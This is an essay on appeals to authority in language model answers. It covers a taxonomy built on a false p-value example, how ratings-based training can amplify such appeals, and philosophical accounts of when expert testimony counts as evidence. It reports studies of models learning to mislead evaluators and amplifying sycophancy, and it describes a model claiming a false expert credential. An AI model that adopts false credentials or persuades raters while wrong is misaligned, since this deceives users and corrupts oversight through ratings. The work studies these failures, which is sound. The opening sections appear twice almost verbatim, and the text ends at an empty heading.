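# Appeals to authority, expertise and consensus in language model arguments

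## What counts as an appeal to authority, and how raters come into it

An appeal to authority supports a claim by pointing to who holds or follows it, rather than by giving reasons for it. Ordinary life depends on such appeals, since nobody can check everything a doctor or an engineer tells them. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make them. A model may write that experts agree with its answer or that a named study supports it, or it may introduce itself as a physician. When the answer is wrong, the appeal may lead a reader to accept something they would otherwise have doubted. Companies train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so if appeals to authority earn good ratings, training can make them more frequent.

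Textbooks often use "appeal to authority" only for a fault in reasoning. Jarrette and Daly, in *Appeal to Authority*, apply the term to someone who claims that a belief must be true solely because an authority figure said so, without asking whether the authority is relevant or reliable. They also allow that a relevant and reliable authority can properly be part of the support for a claim. A wider sense that covers both sound and faulty appeals is more useful for studying language models, because one has to identify an appeal before judging it.

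### One false answer, written five ways

A common misreading of p-values is a good example. Scientists often test a "null hypothesis", usually that a treatment has no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those they observed if the null hypothesis and the rest of their statistical model are correct. Many people wrongly say that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true.

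The American Statistical Association (ASA), the world's largest professional association of statisticians, rejected this reading in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). The second of the statement's six principles is that a p-value does not measure the probability that the studied hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that misunderstandings of this kind persist in every group, including researchers, statisticians and people who teach research methods. A rater who sees the false answer may therefore already believe it.

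Here is the answer bare, and then with each of the four forms that an appeal to authority can take.

| Form | The wrong answer as a model might write it |
|---|---|
| No appeal | A p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. |
| Claim of consensus | Statisticians agree that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. |
| Reference to standard practice | A p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. This is the standard interpretation in published research. |
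| Cited source | According to the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. |
| Expert persona | As a biostatistician with twenty years of experience, I can tell you that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. |

A claim of consensus states that experts, studies or most people agree. Some researchers would split this category. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) asked trained annotators to mark passages in 50 news articles that could trigger a reader's cognitive biases, with separate labels for appeals to a crowd and appeals to a specific authority. They warn that annotators easily confuse the two and that one passage may carry both. "Statisticians agree" fits both labels because it appeals to a group of authorities.

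A reference to standard practice is a claim that the answer follows what professionals normally do or what guidelines prescribe. A cited source is a named person, institution, paper or link offered in support. It is the easiest of the four to check, because a reader can open the ASA's statement and find the opposite. In an expert persona, the model presents itself as a professional, whether or not it was instructed to. In the last row of the table, the model claims to be a biostatistician with twenty years of experience. The claim is false, but the sentence would read the same if a real biostatistician had written it.

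### Reasons, tone and true reports

None of the five versions gives a reason, which would bear directly on the claim no matter who said it. *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals* (Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel, 2022) gives one that refutes the false answer. The test assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so its result cannot be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose that scientists test 1,000 treatments, of which 900 do nothing. About 27 of the 900 will produce a p-value of 0.03 or less. If 60 of the 100 working treatments do so as well, then 87 treatments pass, and the null hypothesis is true for 27 of them, or 31%. If only 500 of the 1,000 treatments did nothing, and the same share of working treatments passed, the figure would be about 5% at the same p-value threshold.

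Wrong answers can come with reasons too. A model might write that the p-value is the probability that chance alone produced the data, and that this amounts to the probability of the null hypothesis. The argument fails (the ASA's second principle rejects both its first step and its conclusion), but a rater can find the faulty step, whereas "statisticians agree" gives the rater no step to examine.

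Real prose often includes both a credential and evidence, which makes appeals to authority hard to identify. Fettach and De Bie count a passage as one when the credential "substitutes for, rather than accompanies" the evidence. Their annotators' codebook gives two example sentences about an invented Dr Helena Marsh. The one that calls her a leading nutrition expert who warns of "potentially devastating" effects counts as an appeal to authority, but the one in which she reports a 12% increase in adverse outcomes in a study of 4,200 people does not.

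Even with this rule, the annotators agreed only moderately about which articles contained such a passage. Cohen's kappa was 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of definition affects the labels at least as much as the choice of annotators. Fettach and De Bie compared their labels with those from an earlier project on persuasion techniques in the same articles. Of 12 articles they marked for authority bias, only 3 carried the earlier project's label for appeals to authority. They attribute the difference to their requirement that the credential replace the evidence, although a stricter rule alone would be expected to produce fewer marked articles, not more. Comparisons between counts of appeals from studies with different codebooks are therefore unreliable.

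Sounding confident is different from appealing to authority. "A p-value of 0.03 definitely means a 3% chance" is assertive but cites no authority, while "One textbook suggests it might mean that" is hedged but still appeals to one. The two can have separate effects, at least when the audience is a language model. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which a note in the prompt pushed one model towards wrong answers, and the researchers varied who had signed the note and how assertively it was worded. When the signature was that of the session's organiser or a professor of the subject, rather than another participant, the model's error rate rose by about 10 percentage points if the note gave no rationale and by about 25 if it gave one. Using assertive rather than hedged wording added 16 and 27 points respectively. Each change therefore had an effect with the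 other held fixed, and a larger effect when the note included a rationale. The experiment covered one model in one language and doesn't show how people respond, but a study of human raters also needs to separate authority from confidence.

A source's authority is easy to confuse with how certain its statement sounds. One set of test wordings in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) runs from "One source suggests the answer might be X" to "According to the verified source, it is X", so the source and the degree of certainty change together. Another set in the same paper separates them by keeping the speaker's statement identical and changing only the line that identifies the speaker as a verified expert source or as the user.

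"Statisticians agree that X" makes a claim about statisticians as well as about X, and one claim can be true while the other is false. The ASA accurately reported expert opinion when it wrote that its principles reflected "widespread consensus in the statistical community". It had consulted more than two dozen experts, chosen for their variety of views. Twenty of them met for two days in October 2015, and months of drafts followed. They disagreed intensely on some points, which the statement largely leaves out. Stuart Hurlbert, in a comment beneath Amstat News' *ASA Releases ‘Statement on Statistical Significance and P-Values’* (2016), complained about several of the statement's formulations but could detect no actual errors.

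The false answer's claim of consensus is a stranger case because many experts make a similar mistake. In the 2022 survey by Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel, 47 of 64 statisticians and epidemiologists wrongly chose the response that a statistically significant result shows the null hypothesis to be improbable. Only 8 of the 64 answered correctly about both the null hypothesis and its alternative. A model that wrote "most statisticians take a significant result to show that the null hypothesis is improbable" would have reported this sample accurately and passed on its mistake. The sample was small and self-selected, however, and no question concerned a 3% chance in particular. By contrast, the version in the table that cites the ASA misrepresents its source.

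References to standard practice are ambiguous in the same way, because what professionals do can differ from what guidelines prescribe. Misreading p-values is common enough to pass for standard practice, but *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, which offers guidance for psychologists, lists reading a p-value as the probability of the null hypothesis among the more severe and widespread misinterpretations. A custom can also persist without any fresh reason. In a remark that helped prompt the ASA's statement, the statistician George Cobb said of the habit of treating 0.05 as a dividing line, "We teach it because it's what we do", and added that people do it because it is what their teachers taught them. Whether a report of expert opinion is good evidence therefore depends on how the experts formed the opinion, as well as on whether they hold it.

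### How ratings become training

A rater is a person or program that judges a model's answer. Lay raters have no training in the answer's subject, expert raters have professional training in it, and automated raters are programs. Approval means judging an answer to be correct, convincing, or better than another. These judgements can differ, since a rater may find an answer convincing while suspecting that it is wrong.

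Developers use such judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as having three parts. First, people compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Next, developers train a reward model, a program that predicts those preferences and scores new answers. Finally, they train the answering model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty to keep it from changing too much from its starting version.

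The comparisons don't record which answer was true. If raters prefer the false p-value answer more often when it begins "Statisticians agree", the reward model can learn to score that opening highly, and the answering model can raise its score by writing it. When a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code, the score doesn't have to depend on the phrase.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when a trait spreads in this way. The paper is about agreement with a user's false beliefs, but its first theorem applies to any measurable trait of an answer. In its idealised version of training, each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(βr), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. When β is small, a trait becomes more common if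 answers that have it score higher, on average, than answers that lack it.

In the simplest case, a phrase adds a fixed amount d to the score and changes nothing else. Training then multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(βd). If βd is 0.7, the odds double, and a phrase that opened 20% of a model's answers will open 33% of them. If the model never wrote the phrase, its odds start at zero and stay there.

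A modest bias in the ratings may be enough to produce a larger one in a model's answers. In an experiment from *Alignment Tampering* (2026), researchers trained reward models on comparisons in which a small share favoured a biased answer, then used those reward models to select among candidate answers. The bias grew once 5% of the comparisons favoured it, though the bias tested was not an appeal to authority. Training can also exploit more than appeals to authority. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

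There is weak evidence that raters reward authority. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, then estimated how strongly each feature predicted human preference. "Authoritative" ranked second, just behind matching the user's beliefs. However, no single feature shifted the probability of preference by more than about 6 percentage points, and the exact order varied with the set-up. The label also has the ambiguity described above, since an answer may sound authoritative whether or not it appeals to an authority.

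### Approval lift

To find out what an appeal does, one needs the same answers with and without it, and one needs to know which answers are right. Approval lift is the approval rate with the appeal minus the approval rate without it, computed separately for wrong and for right answers:

L(wrong) = P(approve | wrong, appeal) − P(approve | wrong, no appeal)

L(right) = P(approve | right, appeal) − P(approve | right, no appeal)

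In the p-value example, L(wrong) compares the false statement alone with the same statement prefaced by "Statisticians agree that". L(right) makes the same comparison for a correct definition of the p-value.

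## What counts as an appeal to authority, and how raters come into it

An appeal to authority supports a claim by citing who holds or follows it rather than the reasons for it. People rely on such appeals in ordinary life because nobody can check everything a doctor or an engineer tells them. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, make them too. A model may write that experts agree with its answer, that a named study supports it, or even that the model is a physician. If the answer is wrong, the appeal may lead a reader to accept a claim they would otherwise have doubted. Companies train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so if appeals to authority earn good ratings, training can make them more frequent.

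Textbooks often use "appeal to authority" only for a fault in reasoning. Jarrette and Daly, in *Appeal to Authority*, apply the term to someone who claims that a belief must be true solely because an authority figure said so, without asking whether the authority is relevant or reliable. They also accept that a relevant and reliable authority can properly form part of the support for a claim. A wider sense that covers both sound and faulty appeals is more useful for studying language models, because researchers have to identify an appeal before they can judge it.

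### One false answer, written five ways

A common mistake about p-values is a good example. Scientists often test a "null hypothesis", usually that a treatment has no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if the null hypothesis and the rest of their statistical model hold. Many people wrongly think a p-value of 0.03 means the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true.

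The American Statistical Association (ASA), the world's largest professional association of statisticians, rejected this reading in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). The second of the statement's six principles is that a p-value does not measure the probability that the studied hypothesis is true. The misreading is still around. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings of p-values in every group, including researchers, statisticians and people who teach research methods. A rater who sees the false answer may therefore already believe it.

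The answer can stand bare, or with any of the four forms that an appeal to authority can take.

| Form | The wrong answer as a model might write it |
|---|---|
| No appeal | A p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. |
| Claim of consensus | Statisticians agree that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. |
| Reference to standard practice | A p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. This is the standard interpretation in published research. |
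| Cited source | According to the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. |
| Expert persona | As a biostatistician with twenty years of experience, I can tell you that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. |

A claim of consensus states that experts, studies or most people agree, though some researchers would separate appeals to a crowd from appeals to a specific authority. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) asked trained annotators to mark passages in 50 news articles that could trigger a reader's cognitive biases, and gave the two appeals separate labels. They warn that annotators readily confuse the two and that one passage may carry both labels. "Statisticians agree", for example, appeals to a crowd made up of authorities.

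A reference to standard practice is a claim that the answer follows what professionals normally do or what guidelines prescribe. A cited source is a named person, institution, paper or link that the model gives in support. It is the easiest of the four to check, because a reader can open the ASA's statement, for example, and find the opposite. An expert persona is a professional identity that the model adopts, either on instruction or unprompted. The last row of the table reads as if a biostatistician with twenty years of experience wrote it, and a reader can't tell from the wording that no such person did.

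### Reasons, tone and true reports

None of the five versions gives a reason, meaning something that bears on the claim directly, whoever says it. *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals* (Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel, 2022) explains why the false answer is wrong. The test assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so its result cannot be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose that scientists test 1,000 treatments, of which 900 do nothing. About 27 of the 900 will still produce a p-value of 0.03 or less. If 60 of the 100 working treatments do so as well, then 87 treatments pass, and the null hypothesis is true for 27 of them, or 31%. If only 500 of the 1,000 did nothing, the same p-value threshold and the same success rate among working treatments would give a figure of about 5%.

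A model can also give reasons for a wrong answer. It might write that the p-value is the probability that chance alone produced the data, and that this amounts to the probability of the null hypothesis. The ASA's second principle rejects both the first step and the conclusion, but a rater can examine the argument and find the faulty step, which isn't possible when the model only writes "statisticians agree".

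Writers often give a credential and evidence together, which makes it hard to decide what counts as an appeal to authority. Fettach and De Bie ask whether the credential "substitutes for, rather than accompanies" the evidence. Their annotators' codebook illustrates this with an invented Dr Helena Marsh. A sentence in which she is a leading nutrition expert warning of "potentially devastating" effects counts as an appeal to authority, but one in which she reports a 12% increase in adverse outcomes in a study of 4,200 people does not.

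Even with this rule, the annotators agreed only moderately about which articles contained such a passage. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.56, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The definition used affects the labels at least as much as the choice of annotators does. Fettach and De Bie compared their labels with those of an earlier project on persuasion techniques that had covered some of the same articles. Of 12 articles that they marked for authority bias, only 3 carried the earlier project's label for appeals to authority. They attribute the difference to their requirement that the credential replace the evidence, although a stricter rule alone should produce fewer marked articles, not more. Counts of appeals from studies with different codebooks are therefore a poor basis for comparison.

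A confident tone is different from an appeal to authority. "A p-value of 0.03 definitely means a 3% chance" is assertive but cites nobody, while "One textbook suggests it might mean that" is hedged but still an appeal. The two can have separate effects, at least when the audience is a language model. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which a note in the prompt pushed one model towards wrong answers, while the researchers varied who signed the note and how assertively it was worded. A signature from the session's organiser or a professor of the subject, rather than from another participant, raised the model's error rate by about 10 percentage points when the note gave no rationale and by about 25 when it did. Assertive rather than hedged wording raised it by 16 and 27 points respectively. Each had an effect with the other held fixed. The experiment covered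 one model in one language and doesn't show how people respond, but a study of human raters also needs to separate authority from tone.

It is easy to confuse a source's authority with the certainty of its wording. One set of test wordings in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) runs from "One source suggests the answer might be X" to "According to the verified source, it is X", so the source and the degree of certainty change together. Another set in the same paper separates them by keeping the speaker's statement identical and changing only the line that identifies the speaker as a verified expert source or as the user.

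An appeal to authority can itself be true or false, because "Statisticians agree that X" is a claim about statisticians as well as about X. One claim can be right while the other is wrong. The ASA truly reported expert opinion when it wrote that its principles reflected "widespread consensus in the statistical community". It had approached more than two dozen experts with a wide variety of views; 20 of them met for two days in October 2015, and months of drafts followed. They disagreed intensely on some points, and the statement leaves several of those out. Stuart Hurlbert, in a comment beneath Amstat News' *ASA Releases ‘Statement on Statistical Significance and P-Values’* (2016), complained about some of its formulations but found no actual errors.

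The false answer's claim of consensus may describe what many statisticians believe, even though the belief is wrong. In the 2022 survey by Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel, 47 of 64 statisticians and epidemiologists chose the incorrect response that a statistically significant result shows the null hypothesis to be improbable. Only 8 of the 64 answered correctly about both the null hypothesis and its alternative. The sample was small and self-selected, and the survey included no question about a 3% chance in particular. Still, a model that wrote "most statisticians take a significant result to show that the null hypothesis is improbable" would have reported this sample accurately while repeating its mistake. The version in the table that cites the ASA, by contrast, misrepresents its source.

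References to standard practice are ambiguous in the same way, because what professionals do can differ from what guidelines prescribe. Misreading p-values, for example, is common enough to pass for standard practice. Yet *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, which offers guidance for psychologists, lists reading a p-value as the probability of the null hypothesis among the more severe and widespread misinterpretations. A custom can also persist without any new reason for it. In a discussion that helped prompt the ASA's statement, the statistician George Cobb said of treating 0.05 as a dividing line, "We teach it because it's what we do", and added that people do it because their teachers taught it to them. Whether a report of expert opinion is good evidence therefore depends on how the experts formed the opinion, as well as on whether they hold it.

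### How ratings become training

A rater is whoever judges a model's answer. Lay raters have no training in the answer's subject, expert raters have professional training in it, and automated raters are programs. Approval is the rater's judgement that an answer is correct, convincing, or better than another. A rater may find an answer convincing even while suspecting that it is wrong.

Developers use such judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as having three parts. First, people compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Next, developers train a reward model, a program that predicts those preferences and scores new answers. Finally, they train the answering model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

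The comparisons record which answer raters preferred, but not which was true. If raters prefer the false p-value answer more often when it begins "Statisticians agree", the reward model can learn to score that opening highly, and the answering model can raise its score by using it. When a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code, the phrase need not raise the score.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a trait spreads in this way. They study agreement with a user's false beliefs, but their first theorem holds for any measurable trait of an answer. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When β is small, a trait becomes more common if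 answers that have it score higher, on average, than answers that lack it.

In the simplest case, a phrase adds a fixed amount d to the score and the answers are otherwise alike. Training then multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(βd). If βd is 0.7, the odds double, so a phrase that opened 20% of a model's answers before training will open 33% of them afterward. If the model never wrote the phrase before training, its odds stay at zero.

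A modest bias in the ratings may be enough to make a model's answers more biased. In an experiment from *Alignment Tampering* (2026), researchers trained reward models on sets of comparisons in which a small share favoured a biased answer, then used them to select among candidate answers. The bias grew when 5% of the comparisons favoured the biased answer, the highest share they tried. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

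Limited evidence suggests that raters reward authority. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, then estimated how strongly each feature predicted human preference. "Authoritative" ranked second, just behind matching the user's beliefs. However, no feature shifted the probability of preference by more than about 6 percentage points, and the exact order varied with the set-up. The label is also ambiguous, since an answer can sound authoritative without citing an authority.

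### Approval lift

To find out what an appeal does, one needs the same answers with and without it, and one needs to know which answers are right. Approval lift is the approval rate with the appeal minus the approval rate without it, for wrong and for right answers separately:

L(wrong) = P(approve | wrong, appeal) − P(approve | wrong, no appeal)

L(right) = P(approve | right, appeal) − P(approve | right, no appeal)

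For the p-value example, L(wrong) compares the false statement alone with the version that begins "Statisticians agree". L(right) compares a correct definition of the p-value with and without the same opening. Either lift can be negative if the appeal puts raters off.

The difference between the two lifts matters more than either lift alone. Suppose that, without any appeal, raters approve 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The 40-point gap measures how well they tell the two apart, and an appeal changes that gap by L(right) − L(wrong). The invented figures below show two ways an appeal might raise approval.

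| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Appeal, general leniency | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Appeal, lost discrimination | 72% | 50% | 22 points |

Under general leniency, the lift is 10 points for both right and wrong answers. Raters approve more answers but can still tell right from wrong as well as before. Under lost discrimination, the lift is 2 points for right answers and 20 for wrong ones, so approval becomes a weaker sign that an answer is right. A study that tested only wrong answers could not distinguish these cases, because it would find a positive lift in both. General leniency could then be mistaken for evidence that appeals to authority make people worse at spotting errors.

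General leniency can still do harm. If both answers in a comparison open with "Statisticians agree", the extra approval roughly cancels. If only the wrong answer does, its approval rate is 40%, against 70% for a right answer without the phrase, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 30. A model that appeals to authority mainly when it lacks a good answer would therefore benefit from leniency alone.

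Also, because approval rates can't exceed 100%, an appeal that only makes raters more lenient can seem to make them worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For example, if an appeal doubles the odds of approval for every answer, approval rises from 90% to about 95% for right answers and from 30% to about 46% for wrong ones. The lifts are about 5 and 16 points, even though the odds doubled for both. Readers therefore need all four approval rates, not just the two lifts, to tell the two effects apart.

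## When an appeal to experts is good evidence

An appeal to experts can be a good reason to believe something, and philosophers have worked out fairly exact conditions for when it is. They developed these conditions for human experts and human listeners, so the conditions need some adjusting before they apply to a language model's answer.

### Walton's scheme and its six questions

The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, treats "an expert says so" as an argument whose parts a listener can check one at a time. His original version, from 1989, has three premises:

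1. The source is an expert in some domain.
2. The source asserts that the claim is true.
3. The claim falls within that domain.

The conclusion is that one may plausibly take the claim to be true. Walton calls the argument defeasible, meaning that new information can defeat it even if all the premises stay true. One of his examples is the Getty kouros, a statue of a Greek youth that a California museum bought in 1985. The geologist Stanley Margolis concluded that a chemical change in the statue's surface must have taken many centuries, so the statue could not be a modern forgery. In the 1990s the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same change in a laboratory. Margolis was still an expert speaking on his own subject, but his opinion no longer ruled out forgery.

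Walton pairs the scheme with six critical questions. Here they are, put to three versions of the false p-value answer.

| Critical question | "Statisticians agree…" | "According to the ASA's 2016 statement…" | "As a biostatistician…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert? | The answer names nobody to assess | Very credible | No such person exists |
| Field: is the source an expert in the field of the claim? | Yes, as described | Yes | Only as described |
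| Opinion: what did the source assert that implies the claim? | Nothing that a reader can look up | Nothing; the statement rejects the claim | Only the answer itself |
| Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable? | Nobody to assess | Nothing counts against it | The credential is false |
| Consistency: do other experts assert the same? | The ASA contradicts it | The ASA itself contradicts it | The ASA contradicts it |
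| Backup evidence: does the assertion rest on evidence? | The answer gives none | The answer gives none | The answer gives none |

The version that cites the ASA does well on expertise, field and trustworthiness, but it is worthless as evidence because the ASA never made the claim. A rater who checks only the source's reputation will miss this. "Statisticians agree" doesn't name an expert or any group that a reader could track down, which Walton lists among the most common problems with everyday appeals to expert opinion.

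He also asks who has to answer each question. In Carneades, a computer model of the scheme, a critic who asks for the evidence behind an opinion defeats the argument unless its proponent supplies some, but a critic who doubts the expert's honesty or suspects that other experts disagree has to give evidence for the doubt. This assumes a conversation. A rater reading a fixed answer has no proponent to question, and so has to look for the missing evidence or mark the answer down for lacking it.

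Mizrahi criticised Walton's scheme in 2013, arguing that appeals to expert opinion are weak even when their premises are true. He cited research in which experts did only slightly better than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi considers only the bare form, "Expert E says that A, therefore A", and leaves out the questions that separate good appeals from bad ones. This reply is incomplete, because if the experts in a field barely beat chance, an appeal to one of them can pass most of the questions and still deserve little weight. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* addresses the problem more fully by rebuilding Walton's questions from research on what makes experts reliable, then formalising them with probabilities.

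### How far a phrase should move belief

*The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) translates Walton's scheme into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which the weight of an expert's verdict depends on the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. The paper proposes the network as a standard for how people ought to judge such appeals. In two experiments, participants rated how convincing a claim was after an expert had supported it, and their ratings were broadly consistent with the network's predictions.

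The central quantity in a Bayesian account is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a piece of evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false. Suppose that a rater thinks an answer has a 0.6 probability of being right and then notices the phrase "experts agree". Suppose also that the phrase appears with 90% of the model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

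odds after = odds before × P(phrase | right) / P(phrase | wrong)

Before seeing the phrase, the odds that an answer is right are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After seeing it, the odds are 6.75, which is a probability of about 0.87. Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 such answers, 600 are right and 540 of those have the phrase, while 400 are wrong and 80 of those have it. So 540 of the 620 answers with the phrase are right.

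Ignoring the phrase would be a mistake here. A rater who approved every answer containing it and rejected the rest would judge 860 of the 1,000 correctly, compared with 600 for a rater who approved everything. But if the phrase is equally common in right and wrong answers, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the rater's belief that an answer is right should stay at 0.6. If the phrase appears in 30% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, seeing it should lower that belief to about 0.43.

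The same calculation applies to an expert who does barely better than chance. If the expert answers 55% of yes-or-no questions correctly, whether the true answer is yes or no, the likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.45, and the expert's agreement raises the probability of a claim from 0.6 to only about 0.65. The force of Mizrahi's objection therefore depends on how accurate experts are, which varies by field.

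Trustworthiness matters because a source may know the truth and assert something else. The more a source's assertions depend on what pleases the listener, and the less on what is true, the closer its likelihood ratio comes to 1. Training on ratings could weaken a rewarded phrase as evidence in this way. In the simple case from the previous section, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by the same factor in right and wrong answers. If it doubles them, the phrase goes from 90% to about 95% of right answers and from 20% to about 33% of wrong ones, and the likelihood ratio drops from 4.5 to about 2.8. If training multiplies the odds by 20, the shares are about 99% and 83%, and the ratio is about 1.2. A rater who started with a probability of 0.6 that the answer is right should then end at only 0.64.

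These percentages are invented, and a real rater would need a source for them. The same problem arises in forensic science when an expert witness gives an opinion to a court. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) examines how people who receive an expert's opinion can work out their own likelihood ratios for it instead of simply deferring. For "experts agree", a rater would have to count how often a particular model writes the phrase when it is right and when it is wrong, because neither number can be inferred from the phrase itself.

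### Agreement and independence

People give weight to a consensus because several experts are less likely to be wrong than one, and this is true if the experts are independent. Take five experts who each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, with unrelated errors. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If four of the five copy the fifth, the majority is right whenever the fifth is right, which is 70% of the time.

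The gap is larger when all five agree, which is what "experts agree" suggests. Each independent expert contributes a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Multiplying five of these ratios gives about 69, which raises a belief of 0.6 to 0.99. Five copies of the same expert count as one, which raises the belief only to 0.78.

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves the general point. Let X and Y be two experts who both assert a claim H. The likelihood ratio for their joint opinion is

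[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

Here X and Y stand for the first and second experts' assertions of H. The left-hand bracket measures how much evidence X provides alone. The right-hand bracket measures how much Y adds, which depends on whether the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If a disciple repeats everything a guru says, both probabilities in that bracket are 1, so the disciple adds no evidence. The same holds for someone who follows the first expert only 80% or 40% of the time, if the rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong.

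Y doesn't have to work in isolation, though. Goldman allows that Y may listen to X's reasons, look for problems X never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. The ASA's statement largely fits this description. Its experts worked on it together, so their opinions were hardly separate, but a false principle would have had to survive their disagreements. By contrast, if many of the statisticians and epidemiologists who misread significant results in the 2022 survey learned the mistake from the same textbooks and teachers, the number who made it is little evidence for that reading. Goldman thinks such shared influences are widespread within a field, and he rejects the suggestion that a listener may assume experts are independent until there is evidence that they aren't.

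When a model writes "statisticians agree", the reader can't tell how many statisticians agree or how they came to agree. Asking the same model again is a weak check. A second answer can expose a random slip, which is unlikely to recur, but it probably won't expose a misconception the model acquired in training, because both answers come from the same training.

### When common practice is a guide

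A common professional practice is evidence that an answer is correct only if professionals follow the practice partly because the answer is correct. A mechanic whose repair doesn't work finds out when the car won't start, and will probably try something else next time, but a scientist who misreads a p-value may not find out. In terms of likelihood ratios, a common practice supports an answer to the extent that the practice would be less common if the answer were wrong.

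In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, and each lost a barge in a gale the next day. The weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. The only sets aboard belonged to the masters, and only one line of coastal tugs supplied radios as equipment. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a well-known American case, Judge Learned Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable. He granted that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but denied that common practice determines what is reasonable, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

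Hand did not have to overrule a settled practice to decide the case, because he found that there was "no custom at all" about receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), which appears among the later decisions in Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a court in Washington State went further and held eye doctors negligent for following the standard practice of not routinely testing patients under 40 for glaucoma.

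Hand accepted practice as evidence when it came from people well placed to judge. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater that afternoon, and he remarked that courts seldom have such good evidence of impartial expert opinion. Their masters had received the morning forecast or something like it, and had to decide the same question as the court, with their own vessels at stake. He also noted that the later tows were partly following the first, so by Goldman's reasoning the four counted for somewhat less than four separate judgements.

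A court decides how careful someone should have been, which is a different question from whether a statement is true. The same reasoning applies to both, except when the question is itself about practice. For example, a true report of standard practice settles which citation format a journal uses. It doesn't settle the p-value question, because the arithmetic would be the same even if everyone read 0.03 as a 3% chance.

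### Credentials without a person

A language model has no professional licence to lose and has never had a career, so when it writes "As a biostatistician with twenty years of experience", the credential is false, even if the definition of the p-value that follows is correct.

Goldman treats a degree or a licence as a kind of agreement among experts: people already established in a field certify that someone has mastered its methods and basic facts. A listener who can't judge a biostatistician's statistics can rely on the examiners who did. When a language model writes as if it were a biostatistician, it gains credibility from a certification that never took place. A user who asked the model to play that role knows this, but a rater who sees only the answer may not.

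A model that gives a false biography may still be competent. Goldman defines an expert, roughly, as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions, and a model might come close to meeting this definition without any credential. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig says expertise comes from sustained and systematic inquiry, which is harder to attribute to a model. On either view, the evidence for a model's competence would be its results on questions with known answers, and the false biography adds nothing to that evidence. If a person gave a false biography, it would also be a reason to doubt the rest of what they said, since honesty is one of the sub-questions in Walton's scheme.

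### The case for deferring

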